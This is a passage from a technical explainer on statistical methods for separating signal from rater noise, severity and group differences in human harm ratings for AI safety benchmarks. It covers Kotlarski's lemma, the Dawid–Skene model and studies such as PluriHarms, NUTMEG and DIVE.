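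Once we have corrected harm ratings for severity, M is the overall average plus c, and each U is a rater's p + e. The requirement that U₁ averages zero only sets the level of M, since without it we could add 5 to M on every item, subtract 5 from each U, and get the same ratings.

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a quantity X is

φ_X(s) = E[exp(isX)],

where i is the square root of −1 and E means the average over all items. To picture it, wrap the rating scale round a circle so that it completes one turn every 2π/s points, mark where each item's rating lands, and find the average position of the marks. If the scale turns once every 20 points, then ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 all land on the same spot, and their average lies on the rim. Ratings spread evenly round the circle average out to its centre. These averages, taken for every value of s, determine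 the distribution of X completely.

The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions. Writing φ₁ and φ₂ for those of U₁ and U₂, we get

E[exp(is₁X₁ + is₂X₂)] = φ_M(s₁ + s₂) × φ₁(s₁) × φ₂(s₂).

The left side involves only the ratings, so the task is to extract φ_M from the right. Differentiate both sides with respect to s₁, then set s₁ = 0 and s₂ = s. Every characteristic function equals 1 at zero, and its slope there is i times the mean. Since U₁ has mean zero, the term containing the slope of φ₁ vanishes, which leaves

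E[iX₁ exp(isX₂)] = φ_M′(s) × φ₂(s).

Now divide by the characteristic function of X₂ alone, which is φ_M(s) × φ₂(s). U₂ cancels:

E[iX₁ exp(isX₂)] / E[exp(isX₂)] = φ_M′(s) / φ_M(s).

The right side is the slope of log φ_M(s). Since log φ_M(0) = 0, integrating the slope from 0 to s gives log φ_M(s), which determines the distribution of M. Dividing the characteristic function of each rating by φ_M then gives φ₁ and φ₂. *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (Kato, Sasaki and Ura, 2018) states the lemma in this form.

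Near s = 0, the formula reproduces the covariance method, because the curvature of log φ_M at zero is minus the covariance of the two ratings. The next term gives the skewness of c, which measures how lopsided its distribution is:

average of (X₁ − mean)(X₂ − mean)² = average of (M − mean)³.

Li, Perrigne and Vuong applied the lemma to the oil-lease auctions in two steps. The first step corrects for strategic bidding by using kernel estimators, a kind of smoothed histogram, to infer each bidder's information from the bids. Honest ratings would not need this correction. The second step uses characteristic functions computed from the data to split that information into its common and individual parts. They proved that the bids identify the distributions of both parts if values are private, but they needed extra restrictions for a pure common value.

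### Ratings on a scale with ends

To recover M, the proof needs only part of what independence implies. U₁ must average zero whatever the values of M and U₂, and U₂ must be independent of M. Some items may therefore be more divisive than others, as long as divisive items are equally common at every level of c.

Departures cannot be exactly independent of c on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. If they were, any departure that occurs on one prompt could occur on every other. In PluriHarms, the prompts with obvious answers averaged 92 at one end of the scale and 7 at the other, so a departure above +8 would push some rating past 100, and one below −7 would push some rating under 0. All the ratings of any one prompt would therefore have to lie within 15 points of each other, which is not credible for prompts that Li and colleagues chose because people disagree about them.

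Departures from the population's average must shrink near the ends of the scale. If an item's average is 50, the variance of single ratings can be as high as 2,500, but if the average is 95, the variance cannot exceed 475.

When the spread of ratings depends on an item's population average, c, the shape of the recovered distribution is affected more than its variance. Suppose c is 50 for half the items and 90 for the other half, and ratings have a standard deviation of 22 in the first group and 10 in the second. The covariance of two raters is 400, which is the correct variance of c. But the formula for skewness gives −0.5, meaning a longer tail towards low values, although the true distribution of c is symmetrical. The apparent skew comes from the difference in noise between the two groups. A benchmark builder therefore needs weaker assumptions to trust the recovered variance than to trust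 the recovered shape.

Rounding matters less on a fine scale. People who answer from 0 to 100 probably favour multiples of 5 or 10, and two raters who both round 47 to 50 make the same error. But rounding to the nearest 10 adds a variance of only about 8, compared with 400 for p and e in the invented example. When departures are that large, two raters will usually round different numbers, so their rounding errors are nearly unrelated.

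On a five-point scale, rounding is a serious problem. If M and U are independent and always add up to a whole number, the possible values of M must be whole steps apart. Under the lemma, c could therefore take only a few discrete values, even if harm varies smoothly. The Rasch model of the vets' ratings avoids this by placing items on a hidden scale without ends, but it assumes a particular formula for how people choose a score.

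### Weaker conditions and limited data

The original lemma also requires that the characteristic functions never equal zero, because the proof divides by a characteristic function. Suppose a rater's departure is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. If the ratings are wrapped around a circle 20 points in circumference, these departures spread each item's ratings evenly around it. Their average is at the centre whatever c is, so the ratings contain no information about c at the frequency of one turn per 20 points.

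Uniform distributions, truncated bell curves and many discrete distributions have such zeros. Some bounded distributions do meet the requirement, although Franguridi and Moon (2026) write at one point in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* that it rules out all of them. For example, if a quantity equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its characteristic function always stays at least 0.4 away from zero.

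Some condition is necessary, though. Kotlarski gave a counterexample in which the errors erase every frequency above a certain point, so two hidden distributions that differ only above that point produce identical data.

If the zeros are isolated points, we can fill the gaps using the frequencies on either side, because characteristic functions are continuous. Evdokimov and White (2011), in *Some Extensions of a Lemma of Kotlarski*, worked out when this succeeds. They set s₁ = s and s₂ = −s, so that s₁ + s₂ = 0 and φ_M drops out of the denominator. The characteristic function of M may then have zeros anywhere, that of U₂ may have isolated zeros, and that of U₁ may have zeros wherever its slope is not also zero, which covers the uniform case. They also proved that it is enough for large values of U₁ to be at least exponentially rare. Departures on a 0 to 100 scale always meet this condition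 because they cannot exceed 100 points. But every version still assumes the departures are independent of c.

Franguridi and Moon extend the lemma to data in which each observation has an item part, a rater part and a remainder. When two raters have judged the same two items, comparing their scores on one item gives the distribution of the item part, and comparing one rater's scores on the two items gives the distribution of the rater part, severity. Dividing the characteristic function of a rating by the characteristic functions of these two parts gives that of the remainder, p + e, which determines its distribution. They show that this works for many such blocks of four ratings if all the parts are independent.

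Even when its assumptions hold, the lemma can require far more data than a benchmark has, because identification assumes unlimited data. Suppose c takes only the values 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, representing five grades of harm, and the departures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. At the frequency that repeats every 20 points, the characteristic function of c has a size of 1, the largest possible. For the average of two raters, noise shrinks this to about 1/19,000. With 1,000 items, chance alone produces values of around 1/30, so nobody could tell the five grades from a smooth spread. With 100 raters per item, the size would be 0.82, and a plain histogram of the averages would show the grades.

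Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Kato and colleagues point out that for twenty years economists had no proven way to put a confidence band around a distribution recovered with the lemma, and that some used a resampling method without a theoretical guarantee. Their solution avoids the division. If a candidate distribution for M is correct, then

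E[(iX₁φ_M(s) − φ_M′(s)) exp(isX₂)] = 0

for every s. They test candidates against this condition and keep all those that the data do not reject, and the band covers every distribution that survives. It remains valid when characteristic functions have zeros.

### Large gaps and several hidden quantities

A newer method, from Luo's (2026) *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics*, also avoids the division, but by using the cases where two measurements differ most. Suppose departures always lie between −30 and +30, and Mia gives an item 20 while Omar gives it 79. The gap is 59, one point short of the maximum of 60. Mia's departure must be between −30 and −29 and Omar's between +29 and +30, so the population's average is between 49 and 50. Repeating this for every item with a gap near the maximum reveals the distribution of M.

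The method also works for unbounded departures if very large ones are rarer than under a bell curve. A large gap then most likely comes from two departures of roughly equal size in opposite directions, and the larger the gap, the more precisely its size determines both departures. Under a bell curve, the uncertainty about how the gap divides stays the same as the gap grows. Luo proves identification but does not develop an estimator. The argument also covers data sets that record only some of the ranked values, such as the two highest bids.

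This method is poorly suited to harm ratings because it assumes that large gaps occur equally often at every level of c. Items near the ends of the scale leave little room for disagreement, so most items with very large gaps would be borderline. The method would therefore estimate the distribution of c among borderline items rather than in the whole benchmark. Many large gaps may also come from careless answers.

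The hidden quantity may itself have several parts, such as physical danger and offensiveness. Hu (2025), in *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models*, shows how three sets of measurements can recover several hidden factors at once. If three raters each answer K₁, K₂ and K₃ questions about an item, the number of factors they can reveal is at most

(K₁ + K₂ + K₃)/2 − 1,

provided the questions are different enough from each other. Three raters answering four questions each could therefore reveal up to five factors. One rater's errors may be correlated across questions, but they must be independent of the other raters' errors. In the basic version the factors must be independent of one another, and each must have a skewed distribution, because the method works by multiplying three measurements together and a symmetrical factor would contribute nothing to the average product.

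### The Dawid–Skene model for yes/no labels

Kotlarski's lemma does not suit yes/no labels, because the possible error depends completely on the item. A harmful item can only be mislabelled as harmless, and a harmless item only as harmful. The standard alternative comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often different observers record a patient's condition wrongly when nobody knows the right answer.

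In their model each item belongs to one hidden class, here harmful or harmless. Each rater has one chance of flagging a harmful item and another chance of flagging a harmless one. Under conditional independence, we can multiply the raters' chances once the class is fixed. For example, the share of items that all three raters flag is

share harmful × (product of their chances of flagging a harmful item)

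\+ share harmless × (product of their chances of flagging a harmless item).

Three raters who each label an item harmful or harmless can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the share of harmful items and, for each rater, the chance of labelling a harmful item harmful and the chance of labelling a harmless item harmful. Two raters would give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so no amount of data could determine them all.

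Dawid and Skene estimated the unknowns with the EM algorithm. It starts from a rough guess at each item's class, such as the majority vote, and uses this to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for these models, warns that EM often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. An error rate of 0 is implausible for most raters, because it means they never make that mistake.

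In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested six models on four language data sets. They found that models with separate terms for raters generally did better, but could fit chance patterns when they estimated each rater in isolation. One remedy, which one of the six models used, is to pull each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters.

### Solving for three raters by hand

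A simpler version of the model has a solution that needs only a pocket calculator. Code "harmful" as +1 and "harmless" as −1, and multiply two raters' labels for each item. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Suppose three raters give these averages:

| Pair | Items on which they agree | Average product |
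|---|---|---|
| Mia and Omar | 74% | 0.48 |
| Mia and Ruth | 70% | 0.40 |
| Omar and Ruth | 65% | 0.30 |

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, write a rater's accuracy as (1 + θ)/2, so that θ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If raters err independently, the average product for any pair is the product of their two θs. Multiplying Mia's two averages and dividing by the one that leaves her out cancels the other raters:

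θ(Mia)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

Her θ is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.90. In the same way, Omar's θ² is 0.48 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.36 and Ruth's is 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.25, so their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.75. We can calculate all three accuracies without being told which items are harmful.

The same averages would result if all three θs were negative, with accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The raters would then be wrong most of the time, and every label would be reversed. Bonald and Combes exclude this by assuming that the average θ is positive, which the data cannot confirm.

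All three raters must also know something. If Ruth guessed, both of her averages would be zero, and the remaining 0.48 could come from θs of 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5. If raters are only slightly better than guessing, their θs can still be recovered, but only with more items. According to Bonald and Combes's bounds, halving the θs of the most informative raters multiplies the number of items needed by roughly 16.

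The calculation assumes symmetry: each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) distinguishes this symmetric model from the general one, which has separate accuracies for each class. Suppose 30% of items are harmful, and each rater catches only 60% of them but correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones. The average product for every pair is then 0.58, and the formula estimates each rater's accuracy at 88%. Their true overall accuracy is 84.5%, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that they miss 40% of the harmful items. The general model can detect this difference in accuracy between classes, but it requires the frequencies of all eight answer patterns, not just the pairwise agreements.

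### What conditional independence contributes

None of these solutions works without conditional independence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops that assumption for language models acting as raters, because models with similar training may make the same errors. The data then give only a range of possible answers. Three raters might agree because the item is harmful or because they all made the same mistake, and the frequencies of their ratings fit either explanation.

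A fourth rater allows a partial check. In the symmetric model, the average product of the ratings from raters 1 and 2, multiplied by that from raters 3 and 4, should equal the average product from raters 1 and 3 multiplied by that from raters 2 and 4, since both equal the product of all four θs. If two of the raters tend to err together, the equality will usually fail. But the check can't detect an error that all the raters share, because such an error affects the ratings exactly as a property of the item would. The "true class" in the Dawid–Skene model is whatever division of the items makes the raters' remaining differences look unrelated, so it corresponds to c, not h.

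The model also assumes that the items divide into classes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that the model implicitly treats a rater as equally accurate on every item in a class, although some items are harder than others. In harm ratings, the hard items are often the ones the population disagrees about.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the model on DICES, two collections of chatbot conversations that many people labelled safe or unsafe. It assigned a class with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the conversations in one collection and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised safe conversations only 50% to 61% of the time and unsafe ones 78% to 83% of the time. Kohli interprets these results to mean that the model treated legitimate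 disagreement as incompetence. With labels from ten raters per conversation, simple proportions predicted the split among all the raters much more closely than the model's probabilities did. As Kohli acknowledges, this comparison uses the full split as its standard, so it does not show that the model chose the wrong classes.

The false certainty comes from multiplying many small pieces of evidence as if each were independent. Suppose raters flag 80% of unsafe items and 45% of safe ones, which is close to Kohli's estimates, and an item is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before it is rated. If 60 out of 100 raters flag it, the model gives a 99.7% probability that it is safe. If 70 flag it, the model gives a probability above 99.9% that it is unsafe. It is more natural to describe both items as borderline, with the second slightly worse. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine ratings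 by language models, confirms mathematically that the class model is wrong when quality is continuous, and that more data only brings its estimates closer to the best fit a wrong model can achieve.

### The distribution of c, and c for one item

Recovering the distribution of c over a benchmark does not recover c for any particular item. With two raters per item and unlimited items, a builder whose data met the lemma's assumptions would know exactly what share of items has c above 50. But each item would still have only two ratings, so in the invented example each item's c would remain uncertain by about 11 points, however many other items people rated.

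Knowing the distribution of c improves the guess. Suppose two raters give an item an average of 60, and their departures follow a bell curve. If c also follows a bell curve, there is a 71% chance that this item's c is above 50. If c has only the two values 33 and 67, the chance is 85%. Shrinkage towards the mean cannot use this difference because it uses only the variance of c.

With yes/no labels, too, an item can remain in doubt even when each rater's accuracy is known exactly. Bonald and Combes prove that the best way to combine labels is a vote in which each rater's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate. For accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 1.10. If Mia, the most accurate rater, calls an item harmful and the other two call it harmless, they outvote her by 2.49 to 2.20. When half of all items are harmful, the resulting label of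 harmless has a 57% chance of being right. This pattern occurs on about one item in twenty.

More raters would help, but more items would only improve the estimates of the raters' accuracies. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) shows that under the Dawid–Skene model the best achievable error rate falls exponentially with the number of raters. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on 10% of items with three raters, 3% with seven and 0.7% with thirteen.

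Those figures again assume that every item is equally easy. If 55% of the population would call an item harmless and 45% would call it harmful, a majority of thirteen randomly chosen raters would call it harmful 36% of the time.

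## Passing noise, personal views and group differences

Once a builder has estimated the common component, c, and each rater's severity, a, the rest of a rating is p + e, where p is the rater's lasting view and e is passing noise. The rater may hold that view alone or share it with people like her. Averaging out the noise does no harm, but a builder who also averages out lasting views is deciding whose judgement counts.

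### Rating the same item twice

With one rating per person and item, as in PluriHarms, lasting opinion (p) and passing slips (e) appear only as a sum. The invented example splits their total variance of 400 into 250 for p and 150 for e, but the ratings would look the same if all of it came from either one. More items and raters would make the estimate of the total more precise but could not separate the two parts.

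A second rating can. Suppose Ruth rates the whole list again a month later. With her severity removed, her ratings are

first time: c + p(Ruth) + e₁

second time: c + p(Ruth) + e₂.

Both sets of Ruth's ratings include c and p, so their covariance is 300 + 250 = 550. Each set has a variance of 700, so the correlation between them is 550 / 700 = 0.79. The correlation between her ratings and another rater's is still 0.43, because they share only c.

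| Variance of p | Variance of e | Correlation with another rater | Correlation with own earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 150 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The two correlations differ by 0.36, which is the share of the variance in the 700 that comes from p, the personal view. Half the average squared difference between a person's first and second ratings directly gives the variance of e, the passing noise.

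This assumes that the two slips are independent. If Ruth remembers her first answers, she may repeat her slips. With a correlation of 0.5 between e₁ and e₂, her agreement with herself would rise to 0.89, and a builder would estimate the variance of p as 325 instead of 250. The interval between ratings also affects what counts as lasting. A week-long bad mood is part of p if she repeats the ratings the same afternoon, but part of e if she repeats them a month later.

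Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably with the repeat in a different session. For a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If slips follow a bell curve, 20 repeats estimate the variance of e for one person with a typical error of about 32%. Pooling over 100 people reduces the error to about 3%.

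*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On a yes/no question, a 15% chance of a slip in each answer would produce about that rate.

### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few safety data sets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing ones, PluriHarms and PRISM, for similar items that the same person had rated. PRISM records how much people liked the replies of AI models, also on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 similar pairs (36%) in PluriHarms. The researchers argue that many such ratings do not express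 a settled preference.

These rates are not necessarily alarming. In the invented example, p has a larger variance than e, but with bell-shaped noise, exact repeats would still differ by 15 points or more 39% of the time.

Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and only 44 had replies from the same model. Where the replies differed, people may have been right to score them differently. The 20% is also hard to reconcile with a check in the paper's appendix, in which 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent.

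The 44 exact repeats are better evidence that people contradict themselves. A person's scores for the same reply differed by 15 to 90 points, and one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

They sorted the 44 by probable cause:

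- 25 were "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion on the matter.
- 14 were "constructed preferences", meaning opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- Four were apparent misreadings or confusion about the task.
- One was a genuine but unsettled view.

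In the rating model all of these count as e, because the answer changed. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer questions might help with constructed preferences but not with inattention. However, the researchers sorted the changes by their own reading of the content, without asking the raters what they had been thinking.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged only three pairs to be equivalent in meaning. In the other four, one prompt asked for something worse, so a sensible rater would score it higher. By the definitions in the appendix, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 comparisons that count as inconsistent.

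The three equivalent pairs differ a good deal from each other:

| Subject of the pair | Average ratings | Differ by more than 15 | Differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Security research on an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 42% | 24% |

Nearly everyone rated the questions about bank executives close to zero, which left little room for inconsistency. The averages for the two reactor prompts are 15 points apart, so the raters as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not, and part of the change is in c. The security pair is the cleanest test because its averages are almost equal and near the middle of the scale. Its 37% is close to what the invented example predicts for exact repeats, but the example predicts differences of more than 30 points only 8% of the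 time. Real noise may therefore consist of many small changes and some very large ones. Even here, the two wordings differ, and some people may have a stable reason for rating one higher.

### Strict raters can look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher, and that dropping inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority labels. Both results measure consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeats. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into these themes. The researchers then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

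People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.19 points higher on average than people above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient.

But the PluriHarms prompts range from benign to plainly harmful, so people ought to give different scores to prompts in the same theme. As a hypothetical example, two raters never change their minds and use only the scores 0 and 100. The strict rater gives 100 to 90% of prompts about violence and 70% of all prompts. Her scores have a variance of 900 for violence and 2,100 overall, so her ratio is 0.43. The lenient rater gives 100 to 40% of prompts about violence and 20% of all prompts. His variances are 2,400 and 1,600, so his ratio is 1.5. They are equally consistent, but the strict rater has a lower ratio because nearly all her scores for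 violence are at the top of the scale.

Severity alone could therefore produce some or all of the 13-point difference. The ratio also varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008), which suggests that it depends heavily on which prompts a theme contains.

For the majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with drawing panels from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the total of the two. A half that rates 13 points higher would change some borderline prompts to harmful however consistent its members were. Measuring the effect of inconsistency would require first removing each rater's severity, and preferably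 using true repeats to choose the consistent raters.

### Group views and individual views

The lasting part of a rater's departure can itself have two parts:

p = g + q,

where g is the view of this item that members of the rater's group share, relative to the whole population, and q is her own departure from her group. The group might be an age group, a nationality or a profession.

Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, and the variance of p splits into 50 for g and 200 for q. Since p averages zero across the population, the groups' shared departures must be equal and opposite, so if one group is 7 points above the population's average on an item, the other is 7 points below. The covariance between two raters is therefore 300 + 50 = 350 if they are from the same group and 300 − 50 = 250 if they are from different groups, which gives correlations of 0.50 and 0.36.

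This comparison doesn't require people to rate the same item twice. Independent slips by different people don't create extra agreement within a group, so any extra agreement must come from a shared view or a shared habit. But q and e can't be separated when each person rates an item only once.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use this idea to keep the disagreement between groups while discarding careless labels. Where the Dawid–Skene model has one correct label per item, NUTMEG has one for each group. It treats each label as the result of two steps:

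1. The rater either attends to the item or does not. Each rater has her own probability of attending.
2. If she attends, she gives her group's label. If not, she picks a label by personal habit, regardless of the item.

The model then estimates the group labels and attention rates that together best explain the data. Suppose group A calls an item harmless and three members of group B call it harmful. If each member attends 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random, each gives the group's label 95% of the time. Their three answers are then about 6,900 times as likely if group B's label is "harmful" as if it is "harmless", so the model keeps different labels for the two groups. If the item has only one rater from group B, and she attends just 20% of the time, her answer is only 1.5 times as likely if the group's label is "harmful", so it has little effect on the estimate.

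Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single correct label. The simulated raters behaved as NUTMEG assumes, so these results show how it performs in favourable conditions.

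Small groups' labels are still hard to recover when each item has few raters. In a simulation where the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the minority made up 10% of raters, NUTMEG got only 62% of the minority's labels right with three raters per item, because 73% of items then have no rater from the minority. With 15 raters per item, it got 89% right. Copying the majority's true label would have been right on the 80% of items where the groups agreed, and NUTMEG did not beat this until it had nine raters per item.

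The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on labels for politeness and offensiveness and tested how well the classifiers predicted new raters' answers. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than the alternatives when the groups were based on age, gender or education, but not race. For offensiveness, which is closer to harm, NUTMEG's labels made no significant difference with any grouping. The researchers suggest that disagreements about offensiveness were mostly personal. For instance, people differ over whether a compliment that contains a swear word is offensive.

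NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they paid attention, so it treats personal views of this kind, q, as carelessness. In the invented example, q has a variance of 200 and e has a variance of 150, so most of what NUTMEG would discard as noise would be settled opinion.

### Finding groups without demographic data

People who judge harm alike may differ in age or nationality. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) inferred groups of raters from their labels. Ten people each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. All ten agreed on 29% of the comments, judging 23.8% not racist and 5.2% racist. One person flagged 379 comments as racist, while another flagged 1,575.

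In their model each group of raters has its own scale of how racist a comment is. The probability that rater j flags comment i is

Φ(λ × θ − γ),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. θ is the comment's position on the scale of j's group, λ measures how closely j's labels follow that scale, and γ is j's own threshold for calling something racist. Because each person has a threshold, two people who differ only in strictness can belong to the same group. The number of groups is not fixed in advance. The model starts with a preference for few groups and adds one when the labels justify it.

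It found two groups, whose scales had a correlation of 0.60. The groups disagreed most about politically charged comments, where the line between opinion and hateful rhetoric was in dispute. If both groups are equally common in the population, this correlation implies that 80% of the variation in their scores is shared and 20% reflects differences between the groups.

This result comes from only ten raters, so it is weak evidence of how many groups a wider population contains. The model also puts each person in exactly one group, so someone who agrees with one group on religion and the other on crime would fit badly. Still, the method could reveal groups that a questionnaire would miss, and NUTMEG can use groups found in this way.

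### The rules behind a rater's labels

A repeat test can show that a departure lasts, but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who misunderstands the instructions the same way every time will agree with herself perfectly. Her misunderstanding is then part of p, along with other people's moral convictions.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to tell such cases apart by inferring each rater's working rules from their labels. To build their Annotator Policy Models, a language model first lists safety-relevant concepts, such as mentions of a weapon. Software then records which concepts each text contains, without judging whether they are harmful. Finally, the method searches for simple rules that reproduce one rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or if it contains C".

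The researchers first tried this on five language models acting as raters. The rules and a simpler scoring version matched 71% to 83% of labels on held-out texts. In another test, the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe, and then to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference.

The researchers then applied the method to 123 people who had each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations from DICES. They compared each person's rules with rules inferred from labels by safety experts, and found three patterns:

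- Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task, which better instructions could fix. They attribute the other two to an unclear policy, because nobody had told the raters whether changing the subject was good enough. They also compared demographic groups and found that millennials, unlike older raters, tended to object when a chatbot changed the subject after responding kindly to a user who believed the Earth is flat. They see such differences as evidence of different values, although they admit that unclear policy and conflicting values are often hard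 to separate.

The method in effect treats different texts with the same concepts as repeats of one another. If someone's rule predicts her labels for new texts, it cannot be occasion noise. But a rule fitted to 350 labels may also reflect chance patterns, especially when there are many possible combinations of concepts. The rules can only move a text's predicted label towards unsafe, so they are better at describing why a strict rater objects than why someone like Ruth does not. Her belief that adults are entitled to medical information would show up only as a rule that other people have and she lacks.

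### How much demographics and culture explain

Studying group views requires many raters per item from each group, and few safety data sets have them. *Whose View of Safety?* introduced one exception, a set of rated images called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation). Its 636 raters came from intersecting demographic groups.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, compared DIVE with seven other data sets. Of the 1,062 candidates their search found, only these eight recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, based on an international survey of values. They then tested whether adding the zone to age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved predictions of people's ratings.

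Adding the zone led to an improvement in six of the eight data sets, but the improvement was small. On average, the zone explained about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. It added nothing significant in DIVE, whose raters all lived in the UK or the US. Demographics explained about 9% of the variation between DIVE's raters, so more than 90% was between people with the same recorded characteristics. These figures support Xu and Jurgens's warning against inferring an individual's judgement from group membership.

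These percentages describe severity, not p, as with the rater traits in PluriHarms. Two cultures with the same average severity could therefore still disagree strongly about blasphemy and gambling.

In a second analysis, Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items. They combined the zones into four quadrants, according to whether a country's values are more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. For example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant called a comment criticising the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

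About 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the data sets, including DIVE (13.9%). The researchers conclude that a benchmark without raters from the relevant quadrant would wrongly label such items safe.

Some of this 10% is probably due to chance, because the method requires only three raters per quadrant. If 40% of people in each of two quadrants consider an item unsafe, there is no cultural difference, but with three raters from each, the method would still call the item culturally sensitive 21% of the time. Most items had more than three raters per quadrant, but borderline items can still be flagged by chance. Shuffling raters between quadrants at random and rerunning the count would show how many flagged items to expect by chance. With a stricter threshold for certainty, the 10% fell to about 3%.

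Differences in severity probably account for another part. In DIVE, 85 of the 123 culturally sensitive items were unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant, and two other large data sets showed the same imbalance. A group that is stricter about everything would produce this pattern. On most of the rating scales, the analysis counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe, so the result also depends on how readily people use the lowest score.

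### Groups that use the scale differently

Two groups may agree about harm but use a rating scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) studied how people from different demographic groups use a scale to rate the severity of safety violations. Some people use only the ends of the scale, for instance, while others keep all their scores close together.

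Suppose group A uses only 0 and 100, and group B stays between 30 and 70. A rates a mild item 0 and a serious item 100, while B rates them 40 and 60. Both groups average 50, so they have the same severity, yet they differ by 40 points on each item. The rating model would count this as a group difference in p. But both groups put the items in the same order, and with a cut-off of 50 they would agree on the label for each item.

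Nobody can observe the true severity of a violation, so researchers can't compare each group's scores with it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* instead defines "responsiveness to severity" by two properties that researchers can measure from data. The first is whether a rater's scores tend to rise as violations become more severe. The second is how well the scores distinguish between levels of severity. Group A would do well on the first measure, but its scores could not distinguish between two serious items because it gives both 100.

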